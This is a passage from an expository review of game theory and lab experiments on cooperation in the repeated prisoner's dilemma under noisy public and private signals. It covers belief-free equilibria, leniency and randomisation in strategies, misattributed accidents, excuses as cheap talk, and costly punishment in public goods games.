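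Whether the signal identifies the defector explains less of the difference than the theory might suggest. At Ohio State the public number did not show which player had defected, but a player who had cooperated knew that only the partner could have done so. In a group of three or more, that player could not tell which of the others had defected. The Ohio State participants apparently made little use of this private knowledge. In most treatments they applied the same threshold whether or not they had just defected. Aoyagi and Fréchette take this to suggest that participants treated the signal mainly as a cue for both players to switch.

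Knowing how often the signal is wrong probably matters more. The Harvard participants knew the error rate, and those at Ohio State had a chart relating each signal to the partner's likely action. The Purdue participants had to work out for themselves how reliable their evidence was, and many misjudged it. Feinberg and Snyder's 2002 experiment suggests that players also benefit from knowing which evidence is wrong. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that the experimenters occasionally falsified the payoffs players saw, and that players colluded less when nobody told them afterwards which figures had been false.

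## When each player sees only a private signal

Both players see a public signal, however vague it is, so each knows when the other has reason to punish. When North and South rely on separate informants, neither knows what the other has heard. Stigler's price-cutters were in this position because each firm saw only its own sales. Members of the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels took elaborate steps to escape it by sharing their sales figures, according to research cited by Aoyagi and colleagues.

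### Why South would ignore a bad signal

Suppose North and South both play grim, and each is sure that the other does. After the first month, South's informant reports a breach. A grim player always cooperates in the first month, so South concludes that the report is a false alarm. South also kept its own promise, so North has very probably had a good report and intends to keep cooperating. If South starts training, North will probably take it for cheating, so South does better to ignore the report.

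In the private version of the game that Aoyagi and colleagues used, with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, punishing as grim prescribes would be worth about 1.3 rounds of full cooperation to South, compared with about 3.6 for overlooking this one signal and then going back to grim.

North can reason in the same way. But if both sides ignore bad signals, cheating goes unpunished and each would rather defect. This problem doesn't arise under public monitoring, because North sees the bad signal too. North expects South to defect and so defects itself, which makes defecting South's best reply.

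*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) illustrates the difficulty with two traders who exchange fruit twice, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit costs more to send and occasionally spoils on the way. The traders can reward a good first delivery by trading poor fruit in the second exchange, and punish a bad one by refusing to trade again. If both traders could see the condition of both deliveries, this threat would get them to send good fruit in the first exchange, and the loss from mistaken punishments would approach zero as spoilage became rarer.

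When each trader sees only the delivery it receives, and spoilage in one delivery is independent of spoilage in the other, the threat of punishment fails however rare spoilage is. A trader who is certain that the other sent good fruit will blame the journey for a bad delivery and trade again. The traders can sustain cooperation in equilibrium only if they randomise. Bhaskar and van Damme conclude that "cooperation requires defection", since a player will punish only if there is some chance that the other defected.

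### Doubt as a reason to punish

Suppose that 40 percent of the rivals South might face play grim and 60 percent always defect. After a bad signal in the first month, there is only a 6 percent chance that North is a grim player who is still cooperating, so South should stop cooperating. If South instead gets a good signal in the first month and a bad one in the second, the chance is 25 percent, which at these payoffs is high enough that South should keep cooperating. One good signal can therefore make it better for South to ignore the next bad one, so grim again fails to be South's best strategy, this time in the second month.

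In *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, Bhaskar and Obara (2000) built equilibria in which players act on such beliefs, and showed that players can come close to full cooperation when private signals are almost always right. Aoyagi and colleagues note that patient players typically also have to treat the game as several interleaved games, playing each one only once every few rounds. The future of each game then counts for less, which makes punishing worthwhile again.

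### Keeping the other side indifferent

Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way to make beliefs irrelevant. Suppose South's strategy leaves North equally well off cooperating or defecting, whatever South has seen. North then doesn't need to guess what South has seen, and is willing to randomise in whatever proportions make South indifferent too. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other player's private history.

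In the simplest version, a player looks only at the latest signal. South cooperates with probability p after a good signal and q after a bad one, so its responsiveness is p − q. Payoffs are scaled so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a round of mutual defection 0, and g is the gain from defecting. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by g and raises the partner's by 1 + g.

Cooperating this month costs North g and raises the chance of a good signal by 1 − 2ε. A good signal raises the chance that South cooperates next month by p − q, which is worth 1 + g to North if the game continues. Later months don't matter, because South's later moves depend on later signals. North is therefore indifferent when

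g = δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q)(1 + g), or p − q = g / [δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)].

This is another form of the earlier ceiling on forgiveness, but with private signals South must forgive exactly as much as the ceiling allows. If South is less responsive, North prefers to defect every month. If South is more responsive, North prefers to cooperate every month, even after a bad signal about South, so South could cheat without being punished.

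In Aoyagi and colleagues' game, g is 5/14 and δ is 0.9. The required responsiveness is 0.29 if signals are perfect and 0.37 if one in ten is wrong. The table extends the calculation to worse signals. Its last column assumes that both players start by cooperating and always cooperate after a good signal.

| Error rate | Required responsiveness | Share of the value of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
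| 0 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 0.35 | 0.97 | 58% |

Players thus have to retaliate more harshly when their evidence is worse. A less accurate signal depends less on what North does, so South has to react more strongly to each signal to give North the same incentive. Once the error rate rises slightly above 0.35, the required responsiveness exceeds 1, which is impossible, so this kind of equilibrium no longer exists. The loss in the last column is εg/(1 − 2ε), the average payoff lost to retaliation after false alarms. At ε = 0.1 it is only about 4 percent, so private signals need not cause large losses if both players randomise in the right proportions.

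An indifferent player has no reason to use the required probabilities rather than any others. A permanent defector does just as well against a partner who uses them as a player who follows the equilibrium, so defectors could spread through a population without losing anything at first. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable.

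The probabilities also have to match the players' patience exactly. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the required responsiveness is 0.35 rather than 0.37. If North were that patient and South had assumed δ = 0.9, North would prefer to cooperate every month and would stop punishing. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers only strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high δ. With independent private signals, defection in every round is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that meets this requirement.

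Ely and Välimäki used belief-free strategies to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with patient players and accurate private signals. Ely and colleagues found that in most other games these strategies fall well short of a folk theorem, even as the noise disappears.

### The same game with three kinds of evidence

Theory gives little reason to expect ordinary people could cooperate when signals are private, and some earlier experiments were discouraging. In a 2009 study by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, participants changed partners every round within a small group and could not see what happened in other pairs. The grim strategy can in theory sustain cooperation there, because one defection spreads from pair to pair until everyone defects, but participants failed to sustain it.

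Aoyagi and colleagues kept pairs together for the whole game. Their 206 participants at New York University each played under perfect, public or private monitoring. False signals added randomness to earnings under public and private monitoring, so the computer added the same randomness under perfect monitoring to keep the payoffs comparable. After each game, participants saw the full record of both players' moves and signals, so they could learn how many apparent defections had been false alarms.

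The figures below come from the 2015 version of the study. The cooperation rates in the first two rows are for the last four games of each session.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
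| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Share using forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |
| Share always defecting | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Required responsiveness | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Observed responsiveness | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Participants cooperated as much with private signals as with perfect ones. The 12-point gap between public and private monitoring over all rounds was not statistically significant. Participants with private signals also cooperated in the first round far more often than people do in comparable one-shot games, so their cooperation was not just a habit that people bring to any prisoner's dilemma.

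Players with private signals also coordinated surprisingly well. They made the same move 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent with public signals and 72 percent with perfect monitoring. After the first round, their moves matched 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently.

Participants probably avoided the theoretical trap because they had good reason to believe a bad signal. With only 61 percent of players cooperating in the first round, a bad signal about that round reflected a real defection about 85 percent of the time. This resembles the belief-based solution, with the players who always defected creating the necessary doubt about whether an opponent was cooperating.

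With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy, at about 20 percent, was the running count of good and bad signals described earlier. This version defects after a bad first signal but can later tolerate two bad signals in a row, which roughly matches the result of the calculation with grim players and permanent defectors. Another 19 percent used grim with two or three strikes, compared with 7 percent under perfect monitoring and 3 percent under public monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were TFT and ordinary grim, neither of which is lenient.

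The evidence that noise made people more lenient is fairly good. Participants who had always cooperated were significantly less likely to defect after a first bad signal when signals were noisy than when they were perfect. The estimated share of lenient strategies was also higher with noisy signals, although the difference between perfect and private monitoring could be due to chance.

The evidence on forgiveness is weaker. In 2015 Aoyagi and colleagues described play as less forgiving under private monitoring than under public monitoring, but the estimated shares, 45 and 53 percent, did not differ significantly. In the abstract of the published 2019 version, they report only that strategies were more lenient and more complex when monitoring was imperfect.

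### Retaliation with good and bad evidence

Responsiveness in the New York experiment did not follow the belief-free formula. It was highest under perfect monitoring, where the formula requires the least, and significantly below the required level under private monitoring. These comparisons use the average of each participant's own responsiveness. Pooling all choices instead gives a gap of 54 percentage points between cooperation after good and bad signals in the last private game, well above the required 37.

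The pooled gap is probably misleading. Players who always defect provoke retaliation, so they see many bad signals and defect after them, but they would have defected anyway. A player deciding whether to cheat needs to know how a typical partner will react, which the individual averages measure better. But these averages cover only reactions in the next round. A partner who keeps a running count of bad signals may not react to one immediately but may defect sooner after the next, so low responsiveness does not prove that cheating was profitable.

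Kayaba and colleagues tested the effect of signal accuracy directly. At the University of Tokyo, 112 participants received private signals that were right 90 percent of the time, and another 112 received signals that were right 70 percent of the time. Cooperating cost a player 10 points and gave the partner 55, a benefit-cost ratio of 5.5. Each participant played five games, each with an expected length of 30 rounds. The high benefit and long games made a belief-free equilibrium possible even at 70 percent accuracy.

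The table gives individual averages for cooperation after each signal and for observed responsiveness.

| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, round 1 | 91% | 75% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 85% | 60% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 71% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 62% | 46% |
| Observed responsiveness | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Required responsiveness | 0.24 | 0.47 |

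Participants retaliated slightly more than was necessary to offset the gain from defecting when signals were accurate, but only about half as much as necessary when signals were poor. If partners reacted only to the latest signal, a participant who gave up 10 points to cooperate could expect to get back about 13 in the next round with accurate signals, but only about 5 with poor ones. With poor signals, permanent defection would therefore have earned nearly 5 points a round more than unconditional cooperation.

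Participants defected more often when signals were less accurate. The defection rate rose from 38 to 54 percent after bad signals, and rose even more after good ones, from 8 to 29 percent. Responsiveness was too low mainly because participants stopped rewarding good signals reliably, much as Evans and Sesmero found at Purdue. A participant's rival therefore faced more defection but had less reason to cooperate.

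Most participants did not appear to compensate for less accurate signals. Among those who, by Kayaba and colleagues' estimates, reacted only to the latest signal or ignored signals altogether, median responsiveness was 0.25 whether signals were accurate or poor. Participants cooperated less than they would have in the best belief-free equilibrium, which would have produced about 97 percent cooperation with accurate signals and 83 percent with poor ones. The shortfall was larger when signals were poor.

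Players with poor signals could instead collect evidence over many rounds before punishing. Hitoshi Matsushima, one of the experimenters, had proved in 2004 that players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation this way, however inaccurate their private signals are. But fewer participants used strategies that required more than one bad signal before punishing when accuracy was low (an estimated 21 percent) than when it was high (38 percent).

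### Waiting for a second bad signal, or punishing at random?

A player who punishes only some bad signals may be waiting for more evidence or may be choosing at random. The difference should matter to rivals, because they can defect once without risk against a player who always waits for a second bad signal, but risk punishment every time they defect against one who punishes at random.

Fudenberg et al. and Aoyagi et al. attribute most leniency to longer memory, while Kayaba et al. argue that it comes from randomisation. Kayaba et al. estimate that 63 percent of participants with accurate signals and 78 percent with poor signals played some form of generous tit-for-tat. Without those who ignored signals altogether, such as permanent defectors, the shares are 53 and 59 percent.

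These estimates depend on a broad definition of generous TFT. It covers anyone who reacts only to the latest signal and is more likely to cooperate after a good one, even a player who usually defects, cooperating 38 percent of the time after a good signal and 13 percent after a bad one. If generous TFT instead means always cooperating after a good signal and sometimes after a bad one, the estimated shares add up to 25 percent with accurate signals and 7 percent with poor ones.

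The estimates don't clearly favour randomisation over memory either. With accurate signals, the lead of 53 percent to 38 could easily be due to chance, and with poor signals the lead is only marginally significant. The most common single strategy with accurate signals, at 16 percent, combines the two. Players who use it wait for two bad signals in a row and then punish only half the time.

The lists of candidate strategies may have influenced both sides' conclusions. Aoyagi and colleagues' list contains no strategies that randomise. Kayaba and colleagues' list contains 45 strategies that depend on at most the latest signal, but only 12 that punish only after more than one bad signal, and it leaves out the running count, which was common in New York. Someone who keeps a count punishes some bad signals and lets others pass, which could easily look like randomisation in an analysis based only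 on the latest signal.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found strong independent evidence that players randomise. Apart from defectors, they describe two groups of cooperators. These groups cooperate at different rates in the first round, but both then play a rule they call semi-grim. Players following it cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise after anything else. Breitmoser (2013) had proposed this rule in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*.

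Unlike generous TFT, semi-grim depends on a player's own last move as well as the partner's. Participants' own last moves seem to have mattered in the New York data. With private signals, participants who had just seen a good signal cooperated 92 percent of the time if they had cooperated themselves, but only 35 percent if they had defected. A generous TFT player would cooperate equally often in both cases. Some of the gap arises because permanent defectors account for many of the rounds that follow a defection.

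A more decisive test would compare each participant's own choices across rounds in which they had just cooperated and then saw a bad signal. A TF2T player defects if the signal before that was also bad, and otherwise cooperates. A player who randomly forgives half of all bad signals defects half the time in both cases. Pooling participants could hide the effect of memory, because those still cooperating after one bad signal tend to be more forgiving.

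This test needs participants who each see many bad signals. Those in Tokyo made about 150 choices each, and when signals were poor, each saw about 70 bad ones, many directly after another bad one. Researchers could also fit the same list of strategies, including both randomising and long-memory ones, to the Tokyo data and to the New York data, which Aoyagi and colleagues have made public. To avoid favouring whichever kind of strategy has more versions on the list, they should judge the fit by how well it predicts games left out of the estimation.

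A new experiment could ask participants to write down a complete plan before playing. Their plans could include waiting for further signals, punishing with a chosen probability, or both. Kayaba and colleagues would be right if most participants who let a first bad signal pass had planned to punish it with a probability below one, regardless of earlier signals. The explanation based on memory would be right if most of them had instead specified how many bad signals they would tolerate.

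## Mistaking accidents for intent: generosity, trust and explanation

Before responding to a bad signal, a player has to judge what caused it. Misattribution means mistaking an accident for a choice. In 1983 a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union, which shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Cold War tension rose sharply for a short time afterward. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) use this case, which they take from Wu and Axelrod, as an example of how one accident can set off an exchange of hostile acts.

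Even a player who weighs the evidence correctly will sometimes mistake an accident for intent. Psychologists suspect that people make this mistake more often than the evidence justifies. People tend to explain others' actions by their character or intentions and to overlook circumstances, a bias called the fundamental attribution error. They also look harder for an explanation when an outcome has hurt them. If the psychologists are right, noise could damage cooperation even between people who know that accidents happen.

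### A partner who gives one coin more

Van Lange and colleagues analysed the play of 184 participants in Amsterdam. In each round, a participant and a partner had ten coins each and decided how many to give the other. A coin was worth half a guilder to the giver and a whole guilder to the receiver, so the benefit-cost ratio was 2.

The partner was really a computer program that opened with six coins and then followed one of two rules. The strict partner gave as many coins as it had just received, which extends TFT to more than two options. The generous partner gave one coin more than it had just received, up to the maximum of ten. Unlike generous TFT, this rule gives a little extra in every round.

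In 8 of the 53 rounds, the computer removed two coins from a gift. The giver knew about the change, but the receiver saw only the smaller gift. In one group these accidents affected only the participant's gifts, in another only the partner's, and in a third they alternated between the two. A fourth group played without noise. Participants in the noisy games knew that gifts would occasionally be changed, but not how often.

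The table shows the average number of coins participants meant to give and how well-meaning they thought the partner was (a higher rating means more well-meaning).

| | No noise | Noise in both players' gifts | Noise in participant's gifts | Noise in partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins for the strict partner | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Coins for the generous partner | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
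| Rating of the strict partner | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Rating of the generous partner | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Noise lowered gifts to the strict partner by about 2.6 coins, or roughly one standard deviation, but had no detectable effect on gifts to the generous partner. In the noisy games, the generous partner received about 1.5 coins more than the strict one, or 0.6 of a standard deviation. Without noise, the strict partner received slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance.

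Noise mostly kept pairs from building up as much cooperation; it did not make cooperation collapse. Averaged over the two partners, gifts rose from 4.5 coins in the first six rounds to 8.3 in the last five without noise, and from about 4.6 to 6.5 with it.

Most of the benefit of generosity went to the participant. Over all the games, the generous partner earned 7.97 guilders a round and the strict partner 7.86, not a significant difference. Judging from the averages, generosity in the noisy games earned the partner about 0.3 guilders more a round and the participant about 1.5 more. This gives a player who cares about the joint result a strong reason to be generous in this game, but only a weak reason to one who cares only about its own earnings. In an earlier, unpublished experiment by the same three psychologists, where noise could add coins as well as remove them, the generous partner did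 not receive significantly more than the strict one.

### Does goodwill explain the result?

Van Lange and colleagues propose that an accident makes the partner seem less well-meaning, so the participant gives less, and a strict partner then gives less in return. A generous partner's extra coin restores the impression of goodwill. The ratings fit this account, since noise lowered them by about 0.9 points for the strict partner and hardly at all for the generous one.

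When Van Lange and colleagues adjusted for the ratings, the overall difference between the two partners disappeared. Noise still did more harm with the strict partner, although the difference was smaller. But participants gave their ratings after the last round, so some may have thought well of the partner because the game had gone well, rather than the other way round.

The same result could arise even if participants didn't judge their partner's character. Suppose a participant copies the partner's last gift. After an accident removes two coins, the participant and a strict partner pass the loss back and forth forever. A generous partner adds a coin each time the loss reaches it, so gifts return to their old level four rounds later, before the next accident. Kollock's simulations gave similar results with programs that form no impressions, as Van Lange and colleagues acknowledge.

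Participants in the group where accidents affected only their own gifts knew about every accident. They also knew that the computer never changed the partner's gifts, so they could not mistake a partner's accident for intent. Yet they gave the strict partner about as little as the other noisy groups did, and rated it about as harshly. They were responding to a partner that had retaliated for an accident. Strict reciprocity can therefore account for much of the harm without any misattribution by the participant.

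Misattribution may still have had some additional effect on giving. Averaged over both partners, gifts rose from 4.3 to 7.1 coins over the session when accidents affected the participant's own gifts, but only from 4.5 to 6.0 when they affected the partner's, a statistically significant difference.

### Late parcels

Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, used a game in which cooperating took some effort. Players took turns steering through a virtual city to deliver a parcel for each other, with a limit of 25 seconds. Each second of driving earned the driver €0.60 in play money and cost the sender €1.40, so a selfish driver would take longer than necessary. Participants knew that roadblocks might delay either player, but the roadblocks delayed only the partner, again a computer program, by seven seconds each time.

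The second of their two experiments had 122 participants and nine rounds, with roadblocks in three of them. After the first round, the TFT partner took as long as the participant just had, the generous partner took four seconds less, and the stingy partner took four seconds more. In the table, cooperation is the number of seconds left when the participant delivered the parcel. The last column shows how strongly participants thought the partner wanted to out-earn them. Each cell gives the average without noise, then with it.

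| Partner | Cooperation | Trust in partner | Seen as competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 15.1, 13.2 | 4.3, 4.2 | 2.7, 3.1 |
| TFT | 13.4, 11.8 | 4.2, 3.2 | 2.8, 5.2 |
| Stingy | 10.3, 9.6 | 2.8, 2.5 | 5.5, 5.7 |

This is better evidence of misattribution than the coin game provides. When roadblocks delayed the TFT partner, participants thought it almost as competitive as a stingy partner, although it had only matched their speed, and their trust in it fell by about one standard deviation. The generous partner kept its reputation, perhaps partly because its accidents looked smaller. A roadblock made it only three seconds slower than the participant had been, compared with seven for the TFT partner.

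Generosity protected trust much better than it protected cooperation. Noise reduced cooperation with the generous partner by about 2.0 seconds and with the TFT partner by about 1.6. Generosity's advantage showed only in the trend, as cooperation rose over the nine noisy rounds with the generous partner but not with the TFT partner. A longer game might have produced a clear gap, but this one was too short to tell.

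Klapwijk and Van Lange's other experiment, with 204 participants and eight rounds, included a partner that delivered quickly whatever the participant did. Noise significantly reduced cooperation with a TFT partner but not with this unconditional cooperator. They take this as a sign that even unconditional cooperation can work, although decades of earlier experiments had found it less effective than TFT. With only eight rounds, participants may not have had time to learn how safely they could exploit such a partner.

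Accidents may harm cooperation more when people act for an organisation. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) found that noise reduced cooperation more between representatives of groups than between individuals. The representatives were less likely to believe that the other side meant well, and participants who did believe it coped better with noise.

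The Amsterdam group also let players communicate about the noise. In one experiment, communication reduced the harm noise did to cooperation and to players' impressions of each other. In a second, noise did harm, and communication helped, only among people with low trust, who are presumably quicker to suspect bad intent.

The coin and parcel games show how people respond to a generous partner. They can't show how often people choose to be generous, or whether a human partner would learn to exploit it, because the programs followed fixed rules. Participants also played for a supposedly better chance in a raffle, not for cash. Van Lange and colleagues expect generosity to fail against competitive people and when accidents are very frequent. They cite simulations in which giving slightly less than one received works better once noise affects at least half the rounds.

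### When players can see the intention

If uncertainty about intent is the main problem, showing players each other's intentions should solve it. Rand and colleagues did this in the Harvard game with an error rate of 1/8. After each round, players saw both the move their partner had intended and the move the computer had carried out.

If players can see each other's intentions, they can in theory ignore accidents and respond only to intentions, as they would in a game without errors. This matters most at b/c = 1.5, where cooperation is an equilibrium only if intentions are visible.

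| | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation at b/c = 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| Cooperation at b/c = 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Seeing intentions restored cooperation to about the level of the game without errors. Rand and colleagues ran new sessions with visible intentions but used earlier sessions for the hidden-intentions condition, so they did not randomly assign participants to the two conditions. But the gap of 28 percentage points at b/c = 1.5 is probably too large for differences between the groups to explain.

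Participants paid much more attention to intentions than to outcomes. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, the participant's next move matched the intended one 82 percent of the time.

Some people punished accidents even when they knew they were accidents. At b/c = 1.5, an estimated 15 percent used a strategy that treated an unintended defection like an intended one. Rand and colleagues suggest that these participants may have disliked earning less than their partner, or may have feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. At b/c = 4, an estimated 19 percent gave a partner credit for cooperating by accident. Correcting misattribution would therefore remove most but not all retaliation for accidents.

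Participants also used simpler strategies when they could see intentions. Rand and colleagues infer that much of the long memory in the original Harvard games came from people trying to work out what their partner had meant. But that can't be the whole reason for leniency, because at b/c = 4 the estimated share of lenient strategies was still 54 percent with visible intentions, compared with 63 percent with hidden ones. These estimates are imprecise because defections were too rare to show clearly how people would respond to them.

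### Why an excuse should be worthless

Rivals can rarely see each other's intentions, but they can state their own. Suppose a team at North misses the order to halt its training runs, and North tells South that it was an accident. If South always believed this, North could run its training jobs every month and send the same message each time. South should therefore learn nothing from the message, because a cheat wants forgiveness as much as an honest party does and can send the message just as easily.

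Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) note in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* that adding messages about intentions to the noisy Harvard game does not change which equilibria are possible when players don't randomise. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

An excuse is more credible if the party making it also accepts a punishment, as contrite TFT requires. In the noise-free payoffs at b/c = 4, a deliberate defection gains 2 points, but cooperating through one round of retaliation then loses 8, because the player gets −2 instead of 6. A cheat would lose more than it gained, so South would not need to know whether North was telling the truth.

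Cheap talk could also carry information if enough people dislike lying. Arechar and colleagues tested this with 312 participants at the University of Nottingham. They kept the Harvard error rate and continuation probability, and set b/c at 1.5 or 2. In half the sessions, players had to accompany each move with a message stating which move they had chosen. The message always arrived unaltered, and the receiver saw it together with the actual move.

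### How honest the messages were

Participants' messages were true 78 percent of the time at b/c = 2 and 68 percent of the time at b/c = 1.5. These figures are high partly because people who cooperated had no reason to lie about it. Those who chose to defect admitted it about 60 percent of the time at both ratios, but less than half the time when it was their first defection in a game. Nearly all participants lied at least once.

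Admissions became more common as a game went on, mainly after the partner had also admitted to defecting. By then players had little left to gain from deception, and some may have wanted to show that they had defected as punishment.

Most excuses were false. When a player defected and claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true only 24 percent of the time at b/c = 2 and 8 percent of the time at 1.5. Players' overall choices imply that about 10 percent of all defections at b/c = 2, and 4 percent at 1.5, were accidents. An excuse therefore more than doubled the chance that a defection was an accident, though the defection was still much more likely to be deliberate.

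### When players accepted an excuse

Participants judged an excuse partly by the partner's record. The table shows how often participants cooperated after a partner defected, depending on what the partner said about the defection and what the partner had done in the round before.

| Partner's message and earlier behaviour | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed an accident, after cooperating | 31% | 52% |
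| Admitted defecting, after cooperating | 14% | 29% |
| Claimed an accident, after another defection with the same excuse | 7% | 16% |

When the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, an excuse nearly doubled a player's chance of being forgiven if the player had a good record. A second excuse in a row rarely worked. This pattern makes sense because a defection that follows cooperation is more likely to be an accident, as in the Harvard game.

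Messages increased cooperation only at the higher ratio. At b/c = 2, the overall rate rose from 33 to 44 percent, and the first-round rate from 47 to 60 percent. At b/c = 1.5, the overall rate fell from 25 to 21 percent and the first-round rate from 39 to 28 percent, but neither drop was significant at the 5 percent level.

Players chose their first move before they received any message, so forgiving accidents in that game can't explain the first-round increase at b/c = 2. Arechar and colleagues think players expected a fair amount of honesty, which made cooperation look more rewarding, so more of them risked starting with it. At b/c = 1.5, where simple cooperative strategies are not an equilibrium, a claim to have meant well was less credible and may have made players more suspicious.

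### Claims compared with evidence

The Harvard and Nottingham experiments used the same error rate and continuation probability, and both included b/c = 1.5, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between seeing a partner's intention and hearing a claim about it. The last column counts only cases where the intention or message differed from the partner's actual move.

| What players learned | b/c | Cooperation without it | Cooperation with it | Next move matched the intention or message |
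|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true intention (Rand and colleagues) | 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 84% |
| The true intention (Rand and colleagues) | 4 | 59% | 75% | 80% |
| The partner's claim (Arechar and colleagues) | 1.5 | 25% | 21% | 29% |
| The partner's claim (Arechar and colleagues) | 2 | 33% | 44% | 41% |

At b/c = 1.5, where the temptation to cheat was strongest, reliable evidence of intent nearly doubled cooperation, but claims about intent did not increase it. Claims did help at b/c = 2, where cooperation could already be an equilibrium and players mainly needed confidence that others would try it.

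The participants came from different universities, and the Nottingham players cooperated less than the Harvard players even without messages. The messages were also very restricted. People who can write freely might give more persuasive explanations, and free-form messages have often had larger effects in other games.

### Talking before play and during it

Players can talk to agree on a plan as well as to explain accidents. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared talk before a game with talk that continued during it, under perfect and imperfect monitoring. Talking beforehand made players more confident about what the other would do and led to very high cooperation at the start. Under perfect monitoring, talking beforehand was enough to keep cooperation high, but players needed to keep talking to maintain it when monitoring was imperfect.

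In a 2018 version of the study, Dvorak and Fehrler reported that communication increased efficiency under perfect, public and private monitoring. But this benefit may depend on whether the partner is a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares their data on pairs of people with games between people and an AI system. Repeated communication substantially increased cooperation between people but had no detectable effect when the partner was the AI.

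When signals are private, continued talk also lets players tell each other what they have seen. If South tells North that its informant reported a training run in March, North at least knows why South has started training. Theorists showed in 1998 that communication under private monitoring can make more cooperative outcomes possible in equilibrium. The messages in the Nottingham game did not do this, as they were about intentions and both players already saw the same moves.

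## Punishing group members on uncertain evidence

In a two-player game, players usually punish a partner by ceasing to cooperate. In a larger group, this also hurts members who did nothing wrong, and they may stop cooperating too. Economists study an alternative in the public goods game, where members decide how much to contribute to a shared account that benefits everyone. After seeing what the others gave, each member can pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. This costly punishment can target one person without disrupting cooperation among the rest. But the punisher alone bears the cost, while everyone benefits if the target contributes more, so selfish players would leave the punishing to others.

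In experiments with accurate information about contributions, people punish one another and contributions rise, but earnings may not, because punishment costs both sides. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of a public goods game with 7,100 participants, half with punishment and half without. In the larger of two waves, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what members had, but lowered groups' earnings from 71 to 63 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. Its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent increase to a 44 percent decrease, depending on such features as the length of the game and whether members could talk. The 14 features they varied did not include the accuracy of information about contributions.

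### One round with a false record

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have 20 tokens, and each must either keep all of them or contribute all of them. A member who keeps the tokens gets 20 points. A member who contributes them gives 10 points to each of the three, including the contributor. If everyone contributes, each gets 30 points, and if nobody does, each gets 20. Keeping the tokens always earns a member 10 points more than contributing them.

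Ana and Ben contribute and Cleo doesn't, but the public record wrongly lists Ben as a non-contributor. Each point a member spends on punishment takes 3 points from its target. Ana spends 2 points punishing Ben and 2 punishing Cleo, and Ben spends 2 punishing Cleo.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Public record | Contributed | Did not | Did not |
| Points before punishment | 20 | 20 | 40 |
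| Spent on punishing others | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lost to others' punishment | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Final points | 16 | 12 | 28 |

Cleo gained 10 points by keeping her tokens and lost 12 to punishment, so she has a reason to contribute next time. Ben gave up 10 points by contributing, but Ana fined him as heavily as she fined Cleo. Together the three ended with 56 points, fewer than the 60 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

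### More contributions, less money

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, used these payoffs in 50-round games with 339 students in Sydney. In half the treatments, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. Non-contributions were always recorded correctly. Each point spent on punishment took 3 points from the target in the regular-punishment treatments, as in the example, and 6 in the strong-punishment treatments.

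The last two columns of the table compare each treatment with the one that had the same kind of records but no punishment. The loss includes the points members spent on punishing others and the points they lost by being punished.

| Records | Punishment | Contribution (out of 20) | Net earnings | Gain from higher contributions | Loss from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | 22.80 | – | – |
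| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 23.66 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 25.45 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Noisy | None | 4.04 | 22.02 | – | – |
| Noisy | Regular | 9.60 | 19.10 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
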